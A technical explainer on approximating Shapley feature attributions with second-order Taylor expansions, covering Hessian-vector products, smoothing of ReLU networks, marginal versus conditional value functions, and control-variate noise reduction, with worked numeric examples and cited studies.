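Step 3 is a Hessian-vector product. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) credits the method to Pearlmutter, whose algorithm takes time and storage proportional to the number of layers. The step multiplies the gradient by δ before differentiating again. For each input z, g(z)ᵀδ is a single number, so another backward pass gives its gradient, which is Hδ at z = x.

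In the example f = x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2x₂ with δ = (1, 1), the dot product g·δ is (2z₁ + z₂) + (z₁ + 2) = 3z₁ + z₂ + 2. Its gradient is (3, 1), which matches the Hδ found before. The code must hold δ constant during this step. If it computes z − μ inside the function it differentiates, the product rule adds g to the gradient and gives (8, 5) instead.

Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024), in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, confirm that the Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient, to within a small factor, in both JAX and PyTorch. The more efficient version in JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook* combines reverse differentiation with forward differentiation, which tracks the effect of moving the input in one direction. Together, the gradient and displacement-curvature terms for all features take roughly as long to compute as ten runs of the model, whether there are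 20 features or 150,000.

### Computing the variance term

The variance term takes more work because it needs a different combination of Hessian entries for each feature. Multiplying H by a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere gives column j of H. Summing that column's entries, weighted by the covariances Σ_jk, gives (ΣH)_jj. Computing the exact term for all d features this way takes d Hessian-vector products.

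Random vectors offer another way. If ε has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, then

E[ ε_j (Hε)_j ] = Σ_{k} H_jk E[ε_j ε_k] = Σ_{k} H_jk Σ_jk = (ΣH)_jj

A randomly chosen background row minus the mean is such a vector. One Hessian-vector product per row therefore gives an unbiased estimate for every feature without using the matrix Σ.

In the example, the four rows minus their mean are (−1, −2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 2). The products ε_j (Hε)_j for feature 1 are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, and those for feature 2 are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which average 0. Using every row once always gives the exact term for that background, because Σ is the average of ε_j ε_k over the rows. The exact calculation therefore needs d or n products with H, whichever is fewer, where n is the number of background rows.

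Using only some of the rows adds noise. With independent features, the variance of one draw is

σ_j² Σ_{k ≠ j} H_jk² σ_k² + H_jj² Var(ε_j²)

If the features are independent, setting each ε_j to +σ_j or −σ_j at random removes the second part, because ε_j² is then constant. The first part, which comes from the feature's interactions, remains.

Suppose all entries of H are equally large and every feature has variance 1. With 20 features, the noise in one draw is √19, or 4.4, times the quantity being estimated. Reducing it to 10% takes 1,900 draws, which is absurd when 20 products give the exact answer. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with about 150,000 inputs, the numbers are worse:

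| Hessian-vector products needed | 20 features | 150,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement-curvature term | 1 | 1 |
| Exact variance term, one product per feature | 20 | 150,000 |
| Exact variance term, 100 background rows | 100 | 100 |
| Random estimate with 10% noise, all entries of H equal | 1,900 | 15 million |

A small fixed background is therefore the practical choice for images. It also avoids storing Σ, which would have more than 20 billion entries. However, 100 rows represent the population less well than a large sample would.

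The random estimate is more useful when interactions are weak. For 10% noise in the image case, it needs fewer products than the exact column-by-column calculation only if the squared off-diagonal entries in row j of H add up to less than 1,500 times H_jj². Under the same assumptions, summing attributions over 49 equal regions of the image reduces the number of draws needed for 10% noise in each region's total to about 5,000. If the variance term is a small part of the attribution, a rough estimate of it may be enough.

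### What recent measurements show

Recent work on estimating Hessian diagonals mostly concerns a network's weights rather than its inputs. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the random-sign estimator and notes that worst-case guarantees usually weaken as the dimension grows. But if the Hessian's eigenvalues fall off as a power law, the bound on the total variance depends on how fast they fall instead of on the dimension. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) applies a random estimator to a 589,824-weight layer of OPT-125M, a small language model. The estimate from a single product showed the same main pattern as the estimate from 5,000 products, with more noise.

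Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that Hessians with respect to the inputs have the same structure. Attributions also depend on the individual entries, which are harder to get right than the overall pattern.

*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that one product over 128 images takes about 5 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds per image, with the image classifier ResNet-50 on an Apple processor without a graphics card. That product is with respect to the weights. If a product with respect to the pixels takes as long, 100 background rows would take about 4 seconds, and computing 150,000 columns separately would take over an hour and a half.

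For a few hundred features, even the whole Hessian is feasible to compute. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) computed all pairwise interactions from second derivatives for networks with up to 500 inputs. They estimated that a sampling method for Shapley interactions would need 1,000 hours to do the same for 1,000 predictions with 500 inputs.

Taylor-mode differentiation computes first and second derivatives along chosen directions in one forward pass through the network. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) speeds this up when only the sum of the Hessian's diagonal is needed, by adding up the second derivatives during the pass. With 50 inputs, the pass carries 52 vectors instead of 101. This method was faster than repeated ordinary differentiation, which took about 0.6 milliseconds per data point, and used 70–80% as much memory. It is of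 limited use for attributions because they need each diagonal entry separately. However, a weighted version of the sum gives tr(ΣH), which is enough to compute the surrogate's average output.

Some Hessian-based image explanations are much slower. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses rows of the Hessian to find groups of interacting pixels. Its supplement reports 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 seconds for integrated gradients. But scoring the groups takes thousands of gradients, so much of that time may be unrelated to the Hessian. The supplement also times two older methods that search for the change to an image with the greatest effect on the loss. On ImageNet images with a ResNet, the method that uses a Hessian took 2.23 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for the one that doesn't.

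### ReLU networks have no curvature to find

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), in their hidden units. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so H is zero everywhere except at the kinks between linear pieces, where it does not exist. Automatic differentiation returns zeros without raising an error, so the formula reduces to its gradient term g_j δ_j.

Take f(x) = max(0, x), an explained point of 1 and background values of −2 and 0. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the exact attribution is 1. The slope at the explained point is 1 and the displacement is 2, so the formula gives 2.

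A network that ends in a sigmoid or softmax, which turn scores into probabilities, can hide this problem. Its Hessian is not zero, but all the curvature comes from that final function, and the Hessian still misses the kinks in the hidden layers. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2023) tested such Hessians by using them to design small image changes meant to mislead a classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, changes of size 0.4 based on the raw gradient and Hessian reduced accuracy to 32.5%, while changes based only on a gradient averaged over nearby inputs reduced it to 17.0%.

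Averaging the Hessian over nearby inputs doesn't help, because almost every input lies inside a linear piece and contributes zero. The gradients do change from piece to piece, so differences between gradients can recover the curvature. For a quadratic, Hδ is exactly the gradient at x minus the gradient at μ. In the ReLU example this difference is 1 − 0 = 1, the displacement-curvature term is −½ · 2 · 1 = −1, and the attribution comes to the correct value of 1. (Expected gradients avoid second derivatives altogether.)

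### Replacing the ReLU after training

The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth function, most often SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β brings the function closer to the ReLU. Janizek and colleagues replace the ReLU with this function without retraining, and cite a proof that doing so barely changes the network's outputs or first-order attributions. The proof does not cover second derivatives, which cannot converge as β grows because the ReLU's second derivative is undefined at the kink and zero everywhere else. (Their printed formula has −βz in the exponent, which gives the mirror image of the function.)

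As a result, the attribution depends on β. In the example above, the formula with SoftPlus derivatives gives 0.97 for β = 1, 1.24 for β = 2, and 2.00 for β = 10. Setting β = 10 follows the original network most closely but loses nearly all the curvature. The aim is therefore to smooth over a distance comparable to the spread of the background, rather than to match the ReLU as closely as possible.

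Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns in image classifiers and chose a different smooth function. Their printed formula levels off at 1 for large inputs and jumps at zero, so it appears to describe a slope rather than the replacement function. Anyone copying the formula should check this first.

### SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues smooth the network's output instead of its individual units. They replace f(x) with the average of f(x + ε), where ε is normally distributed noise with a chosen covariance matrix C. This average has derivatives of every order, even if f has kinks. Its gradient is the average of the gradients at the noisy inputs, and its Hessian also comes from those gradients:

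H_smooth = C⁻¹ E[ ε ∇f(x + ε)ᵀ ]

This works like a regression of the gradient on the noise. If the slope in feature k tends to be higher where feature j is higher, the two features have a positive interaction.

The estimate takes these steps:

1. Draw noise vectors and compute the gradient at each noisy input.
2. Multiply each noise vector by its gradient to form a d × d table.
3. Average the tables and multiply by C⁻¹.
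4. Average the result with its transpose, because a Hessian must be symmetric.

The number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to d, and the tables need time and memory proportional to d². Torop and colleagues point out that ImageNet images would need tables of about 10¹⁰ entries.

The second-order formula can avoid the tables. If C equals the background covariance Σ, multiplying both sides of the equation by Σ removes the inverse, and the variance term needs only

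(ΣH_smooth)_jj = E[ ε_j ∂_j f(x + ε) ]

This takes one gradient and d multiplications per draw. Pairing each ε with −ε cancels the contribution of the average slope, which would otherwise add noise. Torop and colleagues observed faster convergence with such pairs. The displacement-curvature term needs H_smooth δ, which is C⁻¹ times the average of the product of ε and the scalar ∇f(x + ε)ᵀδ. It therefore doesn't need a table either.

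In a comparison on CIFAR-10, Torop and colleagues measured how well an expansion around each image predicted a ResNet-18's score for the predicted class at nearby points. The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Smoothing | Gradient only, radius 0.25 | With Hessian, radius 0.25 | Gradient only, radius 1 | With Hessian, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | – | 5.0 | – |
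| SoftPlus | 0.013 | 0.0021 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Swish | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.60 | 7.9 |
| SmoothHess | 0.013 | 0.00098 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

SmoothHess did best here and in every other combination of dataset, output and radius in the main experiment, despite a search over only three noise levels, compared with over 100 values of β for SoftPlus. With Swish, another smooth activation, adding the Hessian at radius 1 made the error 13 times as large, and larger than with no smoothing.

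A two-feature test suggests why smoothing the output works better. Torop and colleagues trained a network to imitate 5x₁x₂, 3x₁x₂, 12x₁x₂ and −10x₁x₂ in the four quadrants around the origin. The average interaction is 2.5, and SmoothHess returned about 2.5 at every noise level except the very smallest. The SoftPlus estimate was close to 2.5 only in a narrow range of β, because smoothing each hidden unit separately weights directions unevenly.

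These tests used much shorter distances than a Shapley attribution does. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical CIFAR-10 image is about 14 away from the mean image, whereas the largest radius in the test was 1. Torop and colleagues set the noise level to roughly the radius divided by √d, because high-dimensional noise then falls close to a sphere of that radius. By that logic, attributions need noise with the same standard deviation as the background. In the one-feature ReLU example, the background's standard deviation is 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an attribution of 1.68, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives 1.08, which is close to the correct value.

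### Decision trees and large steps

Decision trees and random forests are piecewise constant, so even their gradients are zero and the formula gives every feature an attribution of zero. In ControlSHAP, Goldwasser and Hooker replace the derivatives with finite differences, which measure how the output changes over a step of definite size. For a numeric feature, they use a step of one standard deviation of that feature. Writing s_j for the step and f(+j) for the output after moving feature j up by one step, a standard set of differences is

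- slope: ( f(+j) − f(−j) ) / (2s_j)
- curvature: ( f(+j) − 2f(x) + f(−j) ) / s_j²
- interaction: ( f(+j, +k) − f(+j) − f(+k) + f(x) ) / (s_j s_k)

Computing the gradient and curvature terms for 20 features takes 231 model runs. Hu and Wang's exact method for models with two-way interactions takes about 4,100 runs with 100 background rows.

The results can be crude. Suppose a tree returns 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, and the background values are −1 and 1. The exact attribution is 0.5 for every positive x. At x = 0.5, a step down crosses the split, and the formula gives 0.875. At x = 1.5, neither step reaches the split, and the formula gives 0. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that tuning the steps to match the model better might help, but they did not try it. They use the result only to reduce sampling noise, where a poor surrogate reduces efficiency but does not itself distort the estimate.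 The exact tree algorithms are a better choice for explaining a tree directly.

### Yes-or-no features

A yes-or-no feature takes only the values 0 and 1, but a smooth model also has outputs for values in between. No data constrain these outputs, but the derivatives depend on them. The models x, x² and x³ give the same predictions at 0 and 1, yet their slopes at x = 1 are 1, 2 and 3, and their second derivatives there are 0, 2 and 6.

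If a fraction p of the background has the value 1, the formula for a single such feature at x = 1 simplifies to

φ = (1 − p) · (g − ½H)

For a 0/1 indicator x, the second-order expansion gives the correct attribution of 1 − p for the models x and x², but 0 for x³ and −2(1 − p) for x⁴. All four models have the same output when x is 0 or 1, so curvature along the indicator has no direct meaning.

Goldwasser and Hooker swap the observed values of categorical features in their finite differences. For a binary feature, one can use the output at 1 minus the output at 0 as the slope and set the curvature to zero. The interaction with a numeric feature is then the change in the numeric feature's slope when the binary feature changes, so one gradient at the swapped input gives the interactions with all numeric features.

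Janizek and colleagues give an example in which this matters. Their network returns a high output when exactly one of two binary features is 1. The output is flat near all four inputs, so the Hessian there is zero. Suppose the outputs are exactly 0 and 1, the slopes are also zero, and all four inputs are equally common. At (1, 0), ordinary derivatives then give both features an attribution of 0. Switching the feature values between 0 and 1 instead gives an interaction of −2 and attributions of 0.25 each, which are the exact Shapley values.

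When a feature with more than two categories is encoded as yes-or-no columns, a valid swap must change two columns together. If month has 12 columns, for example, changing only one from 1 to 0 produces a row with no month. The columns are also dependent, since a row in January cannot be in June, so with whole-row draws the variance term must include their covariances.

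## What changes when features are dependent

The derivation of the second-order formula relies on the fact that, under the marginal value function, an absent feature has the same mean, variance and covariances whichever other features are known. Terms that involve only feature j therefore get a weight of 1, and terms for a pair of features get ½. Under a conditional value function, the same is true only if the features are independent. If they are dependent, the means and covariances of the absent features change whenever another feature becomes known, and the two weights no longer apply.

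### The quadratic surrogate under a Gaussian distribution

Suppose the features have a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Let S be the coalition of known features and A the set of absent ones. Given the known values, the absent features are again Gaussian, and Aas and colleagues use the standard expressions for their mean m and covariance matrix C:

m = μ_A + Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

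C = Σ_AA − Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SA

The subscripts select blocks of μ and Σ, so Σ_AS contains the covariances between absent and known features. The first line is a linear regression of the absent features on the known ones. The second line gives the uncertainty that remains, which does not depend on the known values themselves. Averaging the surrogate q over this distribution gives

v(S) = f(x) − Σ_{k absent} g_k (x_k − m_k) + ½ Σ_{k, l absent} H_kl ( C_kl + (x_k − m_k)(x_l − m_l) )

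This is the earlier expression for v(S) with m in place of μ and C in place of Σ, but m and C must be recomputed for every coalition.

Take the two-feature example f = x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2x₂ at the point (2, 1) again, with means 1 and 0, variances 1 and 4, and a covariance of 1. Knowing that feature 1 is 2 raises the expected value of feature 2 from 0 to 1. Knowing that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected value of feature 1 from 1 to 1.25 and lowers its variance from 1 to 0.75.

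| | Marginal, whole rows | Conditional, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| No feature known | 3 | 3 |
| Feature 1 known | 4 | 8 |
| Feature 2 known | 5 | 5.5625 |
| Both known | 8 | 8 |
| Attributions | (2, 3) | (3.72, 1.28) |

With only feature 2 known, the formula gives 8 − 5 · 0.75 + ½ · 2 · (0.75 + 0.75²) = 5.5625. With only feature 1 known, the expected value of feature 2 happens to equal its actual value. The model is linear in feature 2 once feature 1 is fixed, so the expected output is 8, and learning feature 2 does not change it.

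Feature 1 therefore adds 5 if it comes first and 2.4375 if it comes second, an average of about 3.72. Feature 2 adds 2.5625 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of about 1.28. The ranking of the two features reverses, although the model, the prediction, the means and the covariances are the same. Under the conditional value function, feature 1 also gets credit for the information it carries about feature 2.

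### Why the sum over coalitions remains

Under the marginal value function, when feature j joins a coalition, the terms that contain j drop out of v and the others stay as they were. Under the conditional one, the others change too. For the linear part of q, the gain from adding j to S is

g_j (x_j − m_j(S)) + Σ_{k still absent} g_k ( m_k(S ∪ {j}) − m_k(S) )

where m_k(S) is the expected value of feature k given the features in S. The first part depends on how far feature j is from its predicted value, and the second on how much j changes the predictions for the features that are still absent. Both depend on everything in S, because each coalition has its own matrix Σ_SS to invert. The gain no longer splits into separate pieces for pairs of features, so the Shapley average has nothing to collapse.

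This happens even with the model f = x₁. Suppose there are three features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and the explained point is (1, 1, 1). The expected value of feature 1 is 0 if nothing is known, 0.5 if one other feature is known and ⅔ if both are. Feature 1 therefore adds 1, 0.5 or ⅓, depending on whether it comes first, second or third, and its attribution is the average, 0.61. The other two features get 0.19 each, although the model ignores them. Hu and Wang's shortcut for models with two-way interactions averages only the first and last of these gains, so it gives feature 1 an attribution of 0.67. It fails because the value function contains a three-way effect of ⅓, although the model has no interactions.

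Aas and colleagues knew of no general explicit formula for nonlinear models with dependent features. Some special cases are manageable. For example, if 20 features form five independent groups of four, the Shapley values of a linear function can be computed one group at a time, which takes 5 · 16 = 80 coalitions instead of about a million.

### A first-order formula with reusable matrices

For the conditional value function, Goldwasser and Hooker drop the curvature and use only the first-order expansion. Their Theorem 2 gives its Shapley attributions as

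φ_j = gᵀ D_j (x − μ)

where D_j is a d × d matrix that depends only on Σ. To construct it, let B_S be the matrix that turns the displacement δ into the expected displacement of every feature given those in S. It copies the displacements of the known features and predicts the rest by regression. D_j is the average of B_{S ∪ {j}} − B_S over all orders, with S containing the features that come before j.

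Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) derived this construction for linear models in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using one matrix for x and another for μ. Goldwasser and Hooker noticed that the second matrix is the negative of the first, so one is enough. They also replaced the linear model's coefficients with the gradient.

In the two-feature example, the matrices are

- D₁, with rows (1, −⅛) and (½, 0)
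- D₂, with rows (0, ⅛) and (−½, 1)

The entry ½ in D₁ credits feature 1 with half of the effect that it predicts for feature 2. With g = (5, 4) and δ = (1, 1), the attributions are 6.375 and 2.625. They sum to gᵀδ = 9 instead of the correct total of 5 because the first-order expansion omits the model's strong curvature. The shares are much closer, with feature 1 getting 71% of the total here and 74% in the exact conditional calculation. For independent features, D_j has a 1 in position (j, j) and zeros elsewhere, so only the gradient term g_j δ_j remains.

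Computing all the matrices exactly takes time proportional to d³2^d, according to Chen and colleagues. However, the calculation does not depend on the explained point or the model, so the same matrices work for every prediction and for any other differentiable model with the same features. For 20 features, they contain 8,000 numbers. With more features, one can average over a random sample of feature orders instead, which Chen and colleagues say converges much faster than sampling the attributions themselves.

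A second-order version could use the same idea, but it would have to store averages of products of two matrix entries. This takes up to d⁴ numbers per feature, or 160,000 per feature when there are 20 features.

Theorem 2 requires the expected values of the absent features to be linear in the known ones. This holds for the Gaussian and for the other elliptical distributions, whose densities are constant on ellipsoids around the mean, such as the heavy-tailed multivariate t-distribution. Goldwasser and Hooker explain the extension beyond the Gaussian by saying that the conditional variance does not depend on the known values, but among elliptical distributions this is true only of the Gaussian. Under a t-distribution, for example, the conditional variance is larger when the known features are far from their means.

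The mistake does not affect a first-order formula, which contains no variances, but it would affect a second-order one. If the features follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same means and covariances, the variance of feature 1 given feature 2 is 0.61 instead of 0.75, and the conditional attributions in the example become (3.79, 1.21).

### The dispute over the value function

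The case for marginal sampling is mainly causal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output. To measure an input's contribution, one sets it to a value and observes the output. Setting one input does not change the others, even if the quantities they represent are dependent in the real world, so the absent inputs should keep their ordinary joint distribution. The argument concerns only the numbers that enter the program, so it requires no knowledge of how, for example, income affects debt.

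Janzing and colleagues reject conditional sampling because it can credit features the model never uses, as in the earlier example with f = y². Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with real data when they fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. Conditional sampling gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They worry that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a feature it was required to ignore.

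The main objection to marginal sampling is that it relies on the model's predictions where there are no data. For example, it can combine a floor area of 200 square metres with a studio's room count, though no flat in the training data is like that. Aas and colleagues point out that features are rarely independent in observational data and warn that ignoring strong dependence can make an explanation completely wrong.

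The disagreement between advocates of marginal and conditional attributions is easiest to see when two features always have the same value. The models x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ then make identical predictions for every real input, so data cannot distinguish them. If both displacements equal 1, the marginal attributions are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1), while the conditional ones are (1, 1) for all three. An auditor checking a particular program needs to know which of the three models it contains, but a scientist using the model to learn about the world does not, and would be misled by a difference that came from the fitting procedure.

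Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They recommend marginal attributions when the goal is to be "true to the model" and conditional attributions when the goal is to be "true to the data", and they tested each on a suitable task.

The first task used a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, the features were ranked by attribution and set to their means one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is a weak test, because a logistic regression is linear in log-odds. Setting feature j to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly β_j δ_j, which is its marginal attribution on that scale, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to produce the faster drop.

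The second task used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did, because conditional attribution gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. But Chen and colleagues also found that an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, already divides the credit among them. Changing the model can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the value function.

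Credit for unused features can even be useful. A linear model of mortality did not include body mass index, but the index still received a conditional attribution because it correlates with the other features. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect models that depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that someone deliberately left out, though they acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find the features that stand in for it. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about this same behaviour, and it is informative only if the reader knows that a nonzero attribution doesn't mean the model uses the feature.

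*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which the value function depends on how the features affect each other. Learning a feature's value then changes the expected values of its effects but not those of its causes. In the two-feature example, this gives four possible answers:

| Why the features are correlated | Attributions |
|---|---|
| A common cause | (2, 3) |
| Feature 1 affects feature 2 | (4, 1) |
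| Feature 2 affects feature 1 | (1.72, 3.28) |
| They affect each other | (3.72, 1.28) |

The first row is the marginal result and the last is the conditional one. The data are the same in all four cases, so the analyst has to get the causal direction from outside the data.

*RelShap* (2026) uses knowledge that is easier to obtain, namely that one feature completely determines another but not the reverse. In a linear model of two such features, half of the determined feature's marginal attribution moves to the feature that determines it.

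Whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values is still disputed. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, uses the conditional version but says it should not be presented as the only defensible one, because the two versions estimate different quantities. That seems right. The second-order formula is directly useful only to people who want the marginal quantity.

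### What the formula does at unrealistic inputs

The objection about missing data applies differently to the second-order formula. The formula takes the derivatives at the explained point, which is normally a real input, and uses the quadratic to extrapolate to the patched rows instead of running the model on them.

Suppose two features are both 0 in half of the background and both 4 in the other half. A smooth model adds the two features, and its output rises steeply by another 20 when feature 1 exceeds feature 2 by more than about 3. No row in the data has a gap that large. At (4, 4), the prediction is 8, and the average prediction is 4. Marginal sampling includes the patched row (4, 0), where the model returns 24, so the exact marginal attributions are 7 and −3. At (4, 4), the model has a slope of 1 in each feature and no curvature, so the second-order formula gives 2 and 2, which match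 the conditional attributions.

Many people would prefer the second answer because the first depends entirely on an input that cannot occur. By Janzing and colleagues' standard, though, the formula is wrong, since the program would return 24. The efficiency gap does not reveal this disagreement because it compares the average outputs of f and q over unpatched rows, where the two are identical. Comparing f with q on patched rows would reveal it.

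The formula still assigns values to impossible inputs, but it uses the surrogate's extrapolation instead of the model's prediction. For the row (4, 0), the surrogate outputs 4, and the data don't support that number either. When a model gives reasonable predictions away from the data but isn't close to quadratic, the extrapolation can be worse than the model's prediction.

Taking derivatives at a real input does not fully avoid the problem either. The slope g_j measures the effect of changing feature j while the others stay fixed, and when features are strongly dependent, even a small change of this kind produces an input unlike the data. The models x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ are equal whenever x₁ = x₂, but the formula gives them three different attributions, which match those from exact marginal sampling.

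A conditional value function usually shortens the distance over which the surrogate has to extrapolate. In the Gaussian example, the average squared distance of feature 1 from its actual value is 1.31 when feature 2 is known, compared with 2 under marginal sampling. For feature 2 with feature 1 known, it is 3 instead of 5. The error of a Taylor expansion grows quickly with distance, so the expansion should usually be more accurate than under marginal sampling. An unusual point can be an exception, because if two positively correlated features lie on opposite sides of their means, knowing one makes the prediction for the other worse.

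### Estimating conditional attributions from data

Conditional attributions for the model itself require estimating v(S) for many coalitions. Averaging over the background rows that match the known values rarely works, because continuous values seldom repeat. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value of the explained point is unique in the data, the first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, so all features have equal attributions whatever the model. Accepting near matches helps, but tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different attributions.

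Aas and colleagues instead weight the background rows by how close they are to the known values. This worked well when only a few features were known, so one of their methods uses the weighting for up to three known features and a Gaussian distribution when more are known. Their R package, shapr, implements these methods.

Another approach estimates the conditional expectations by regression, without sampling from the conditional distribution. The expected output given the features in S is the prediction of f(x) from those features with the smallest expected squared error, so one can fit a separate regression for each coalition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, for these regressions. TabPFN makes predictions on a new table without further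 training, which saves a great deal of time when there are thousands of regressions.

The true attributions are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimated coalition values. Lower is better, but the average would not reach zero even with perfect estimates, because a few known features don't fully determine a prediction.

| Data | Average correlation | Model explained | Dependence ignored | Gaussian | Best tree-based regression | Best TabPFN |
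|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | 0.89 | Smooth | 8.68 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.35 | Smooth | 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.20 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

For the two smooth models, the Gaussian assumption provides most of the improvement over ignoring dependence. This is encouraging for Theorem 2, which makes the same assumption, but it doesn't test the Taylor expansion, because these methods all used the real model's outputs.

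Olsen and Christensen write that when TabPFN isn't the best method, it is only marginally worse than the best. This seems inconsistent with the wine data, where TabPFN's score was much closer to the score from ignoring dependence than to the best tree-based score. The wine result supports their recommendation to explain non-smooth models with non-smooth regressions.

In a simulation with eight Gaussian features and known true attributions, methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution were the most accurate. Their accuracy dropped notably when the features had a different distribution.

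TabPFN's main advantage is speed. On a version of the abalone data with eight features, it took about 4 minutes, while the best earlier method took about 12 hours. However, TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the earlier method on an ordinary processor. The number of coalitions still doubles with each added feature. For census data with 14 features, TabPFN took about three days to explain 162 predictions, and a tree-based alternative took 35 days.

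Gnasso adds confidence intervals for each feature's overall importance, but not for single predictions. A feature's importance is how much knowing it reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output, averaged over coalitions. Estimates of squared error from random draws are too large on average, so the method splits the draws into two halves, computes an error from each and multiplies the two errors. In 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. The simulated features were independent, so this result gives little evidence about coverage under dependence, which is the reason for using a conditional method.

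Gnasso also bounds the error from assuming the wrong form of dependence, for example a Gaussian one. The bound shrinks to zero as the assumed form approaches the true one, but it is very loose. For a model that outputs probabilities, overlooking a single correlation of 0.14 is enough to push the bound above 1, even though no feature's importance can exceed 0.25.

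## Using the formula to reduce sampling noise

Goldwasser and Hooker derived the second-order formula to correct sampled attributions rather than replace them. The corrected values still estimate the attributions of the true model f, so the correction can help even when the quadratic surrogate q would be a poor explanation. How much it helps depends on where the sampling noise comes from and whether simpler methods remove the same noise.

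### How sampling estimates an attribution

Permutation sampling estimates φ_j as feature j's average gain over a limited number of random orders. Goldwasser and Hooker repeat the draws for every feature, so 1,000 draws with 20 features require computing 20,000 gains.

KernelSHAP estimates all the attributions at once with a regression. Each sampled coalition is one data point, with v(S) as the outcome and one input for each of the d features, set to 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is absent. A least-squares fit gives one coefficient per feature, under the constraint that the coefficients sum to f(x) minus the expected output. If the regression included every coalition with the right weights, the coefficients would equal the Shapley attributions. The algorithm samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With 20 features, it draws a coalition of size 1 more than five times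 as often as one of size 10.

Both algorithms have two sources of noise. Coalition noise arises because they use only some of the coalitions, and background noise arises if they estimate each v(S) from only a few background rows.

### Correcting one estimate with another

Suppose the same random draws produce an estimate φ̂_j(f) for the model and an estimate φ̂_j(q) for the surrogate. The formula gives the surrogate's exact attribution φ_j(q), which reveals the error in the second estimate. Subtracting a multiple c of that error from the first estimate gives

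φ̃_j = φ̂_j(f) − c · ( φ̂_j(q) − φ_j(q) )

Here φ̂_j(q) serves as a control variate. For any fixed c, the correction averages to zero and so adds no bias. The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(φ̂_j(f)) − 2c · Cov(φ̂_j(f), φ̂_j(q)) + c² · Var(φ̂_j(q))

which is smallest when

c = Cov(φ̂_j(f), φ̂_j(q)) / Var(φ̂_j(q))

With this coefficient, the remaining variance is (1 − ρ²) times the original, where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.71 halves the variance, and one of 0.97 removes 94% of it, the same reduction as taking about 17 times as many draws.

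Only the correlation matters, so q does not have to match f. It only has to move with f from one coalition to the next. For example, let three features in a logistic regression add 3, 2 and 1 to the log-odds, starting from a single reference where the probability is 0.5. The exact attribution of feature 1 is 0.226, but the second-order formula gives 0.029, because the output is nearly flat at the explained point. These are the gains that permutation sampling would draw for feature 1:

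| Features ahead of feature 1 | Probability of the draw | Gain in f | Gain in q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.453 | 0.041 |
| Feature 3 | 1/6 | 0.251 | 0.033 |
| Feature 2 | 1/6 | 0.113 | 0.026 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 0.045 | 0.018 |

As an explanation, the formula is off by a factor of almost eight. It still reduces sampling noise because the surrogate's gains, though far too small, fall as the true gains fall, with a correlation of 0.98. With the best coefficient, about 18.5, the correction removes 97% of the variance.

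A large coefficient multiplies any error in φ_j(q), such as one from using the wrong covariance matrix. With a coefficient of just under 20, an error of 0.001 would bias the corrected attribution by almost 0.02.

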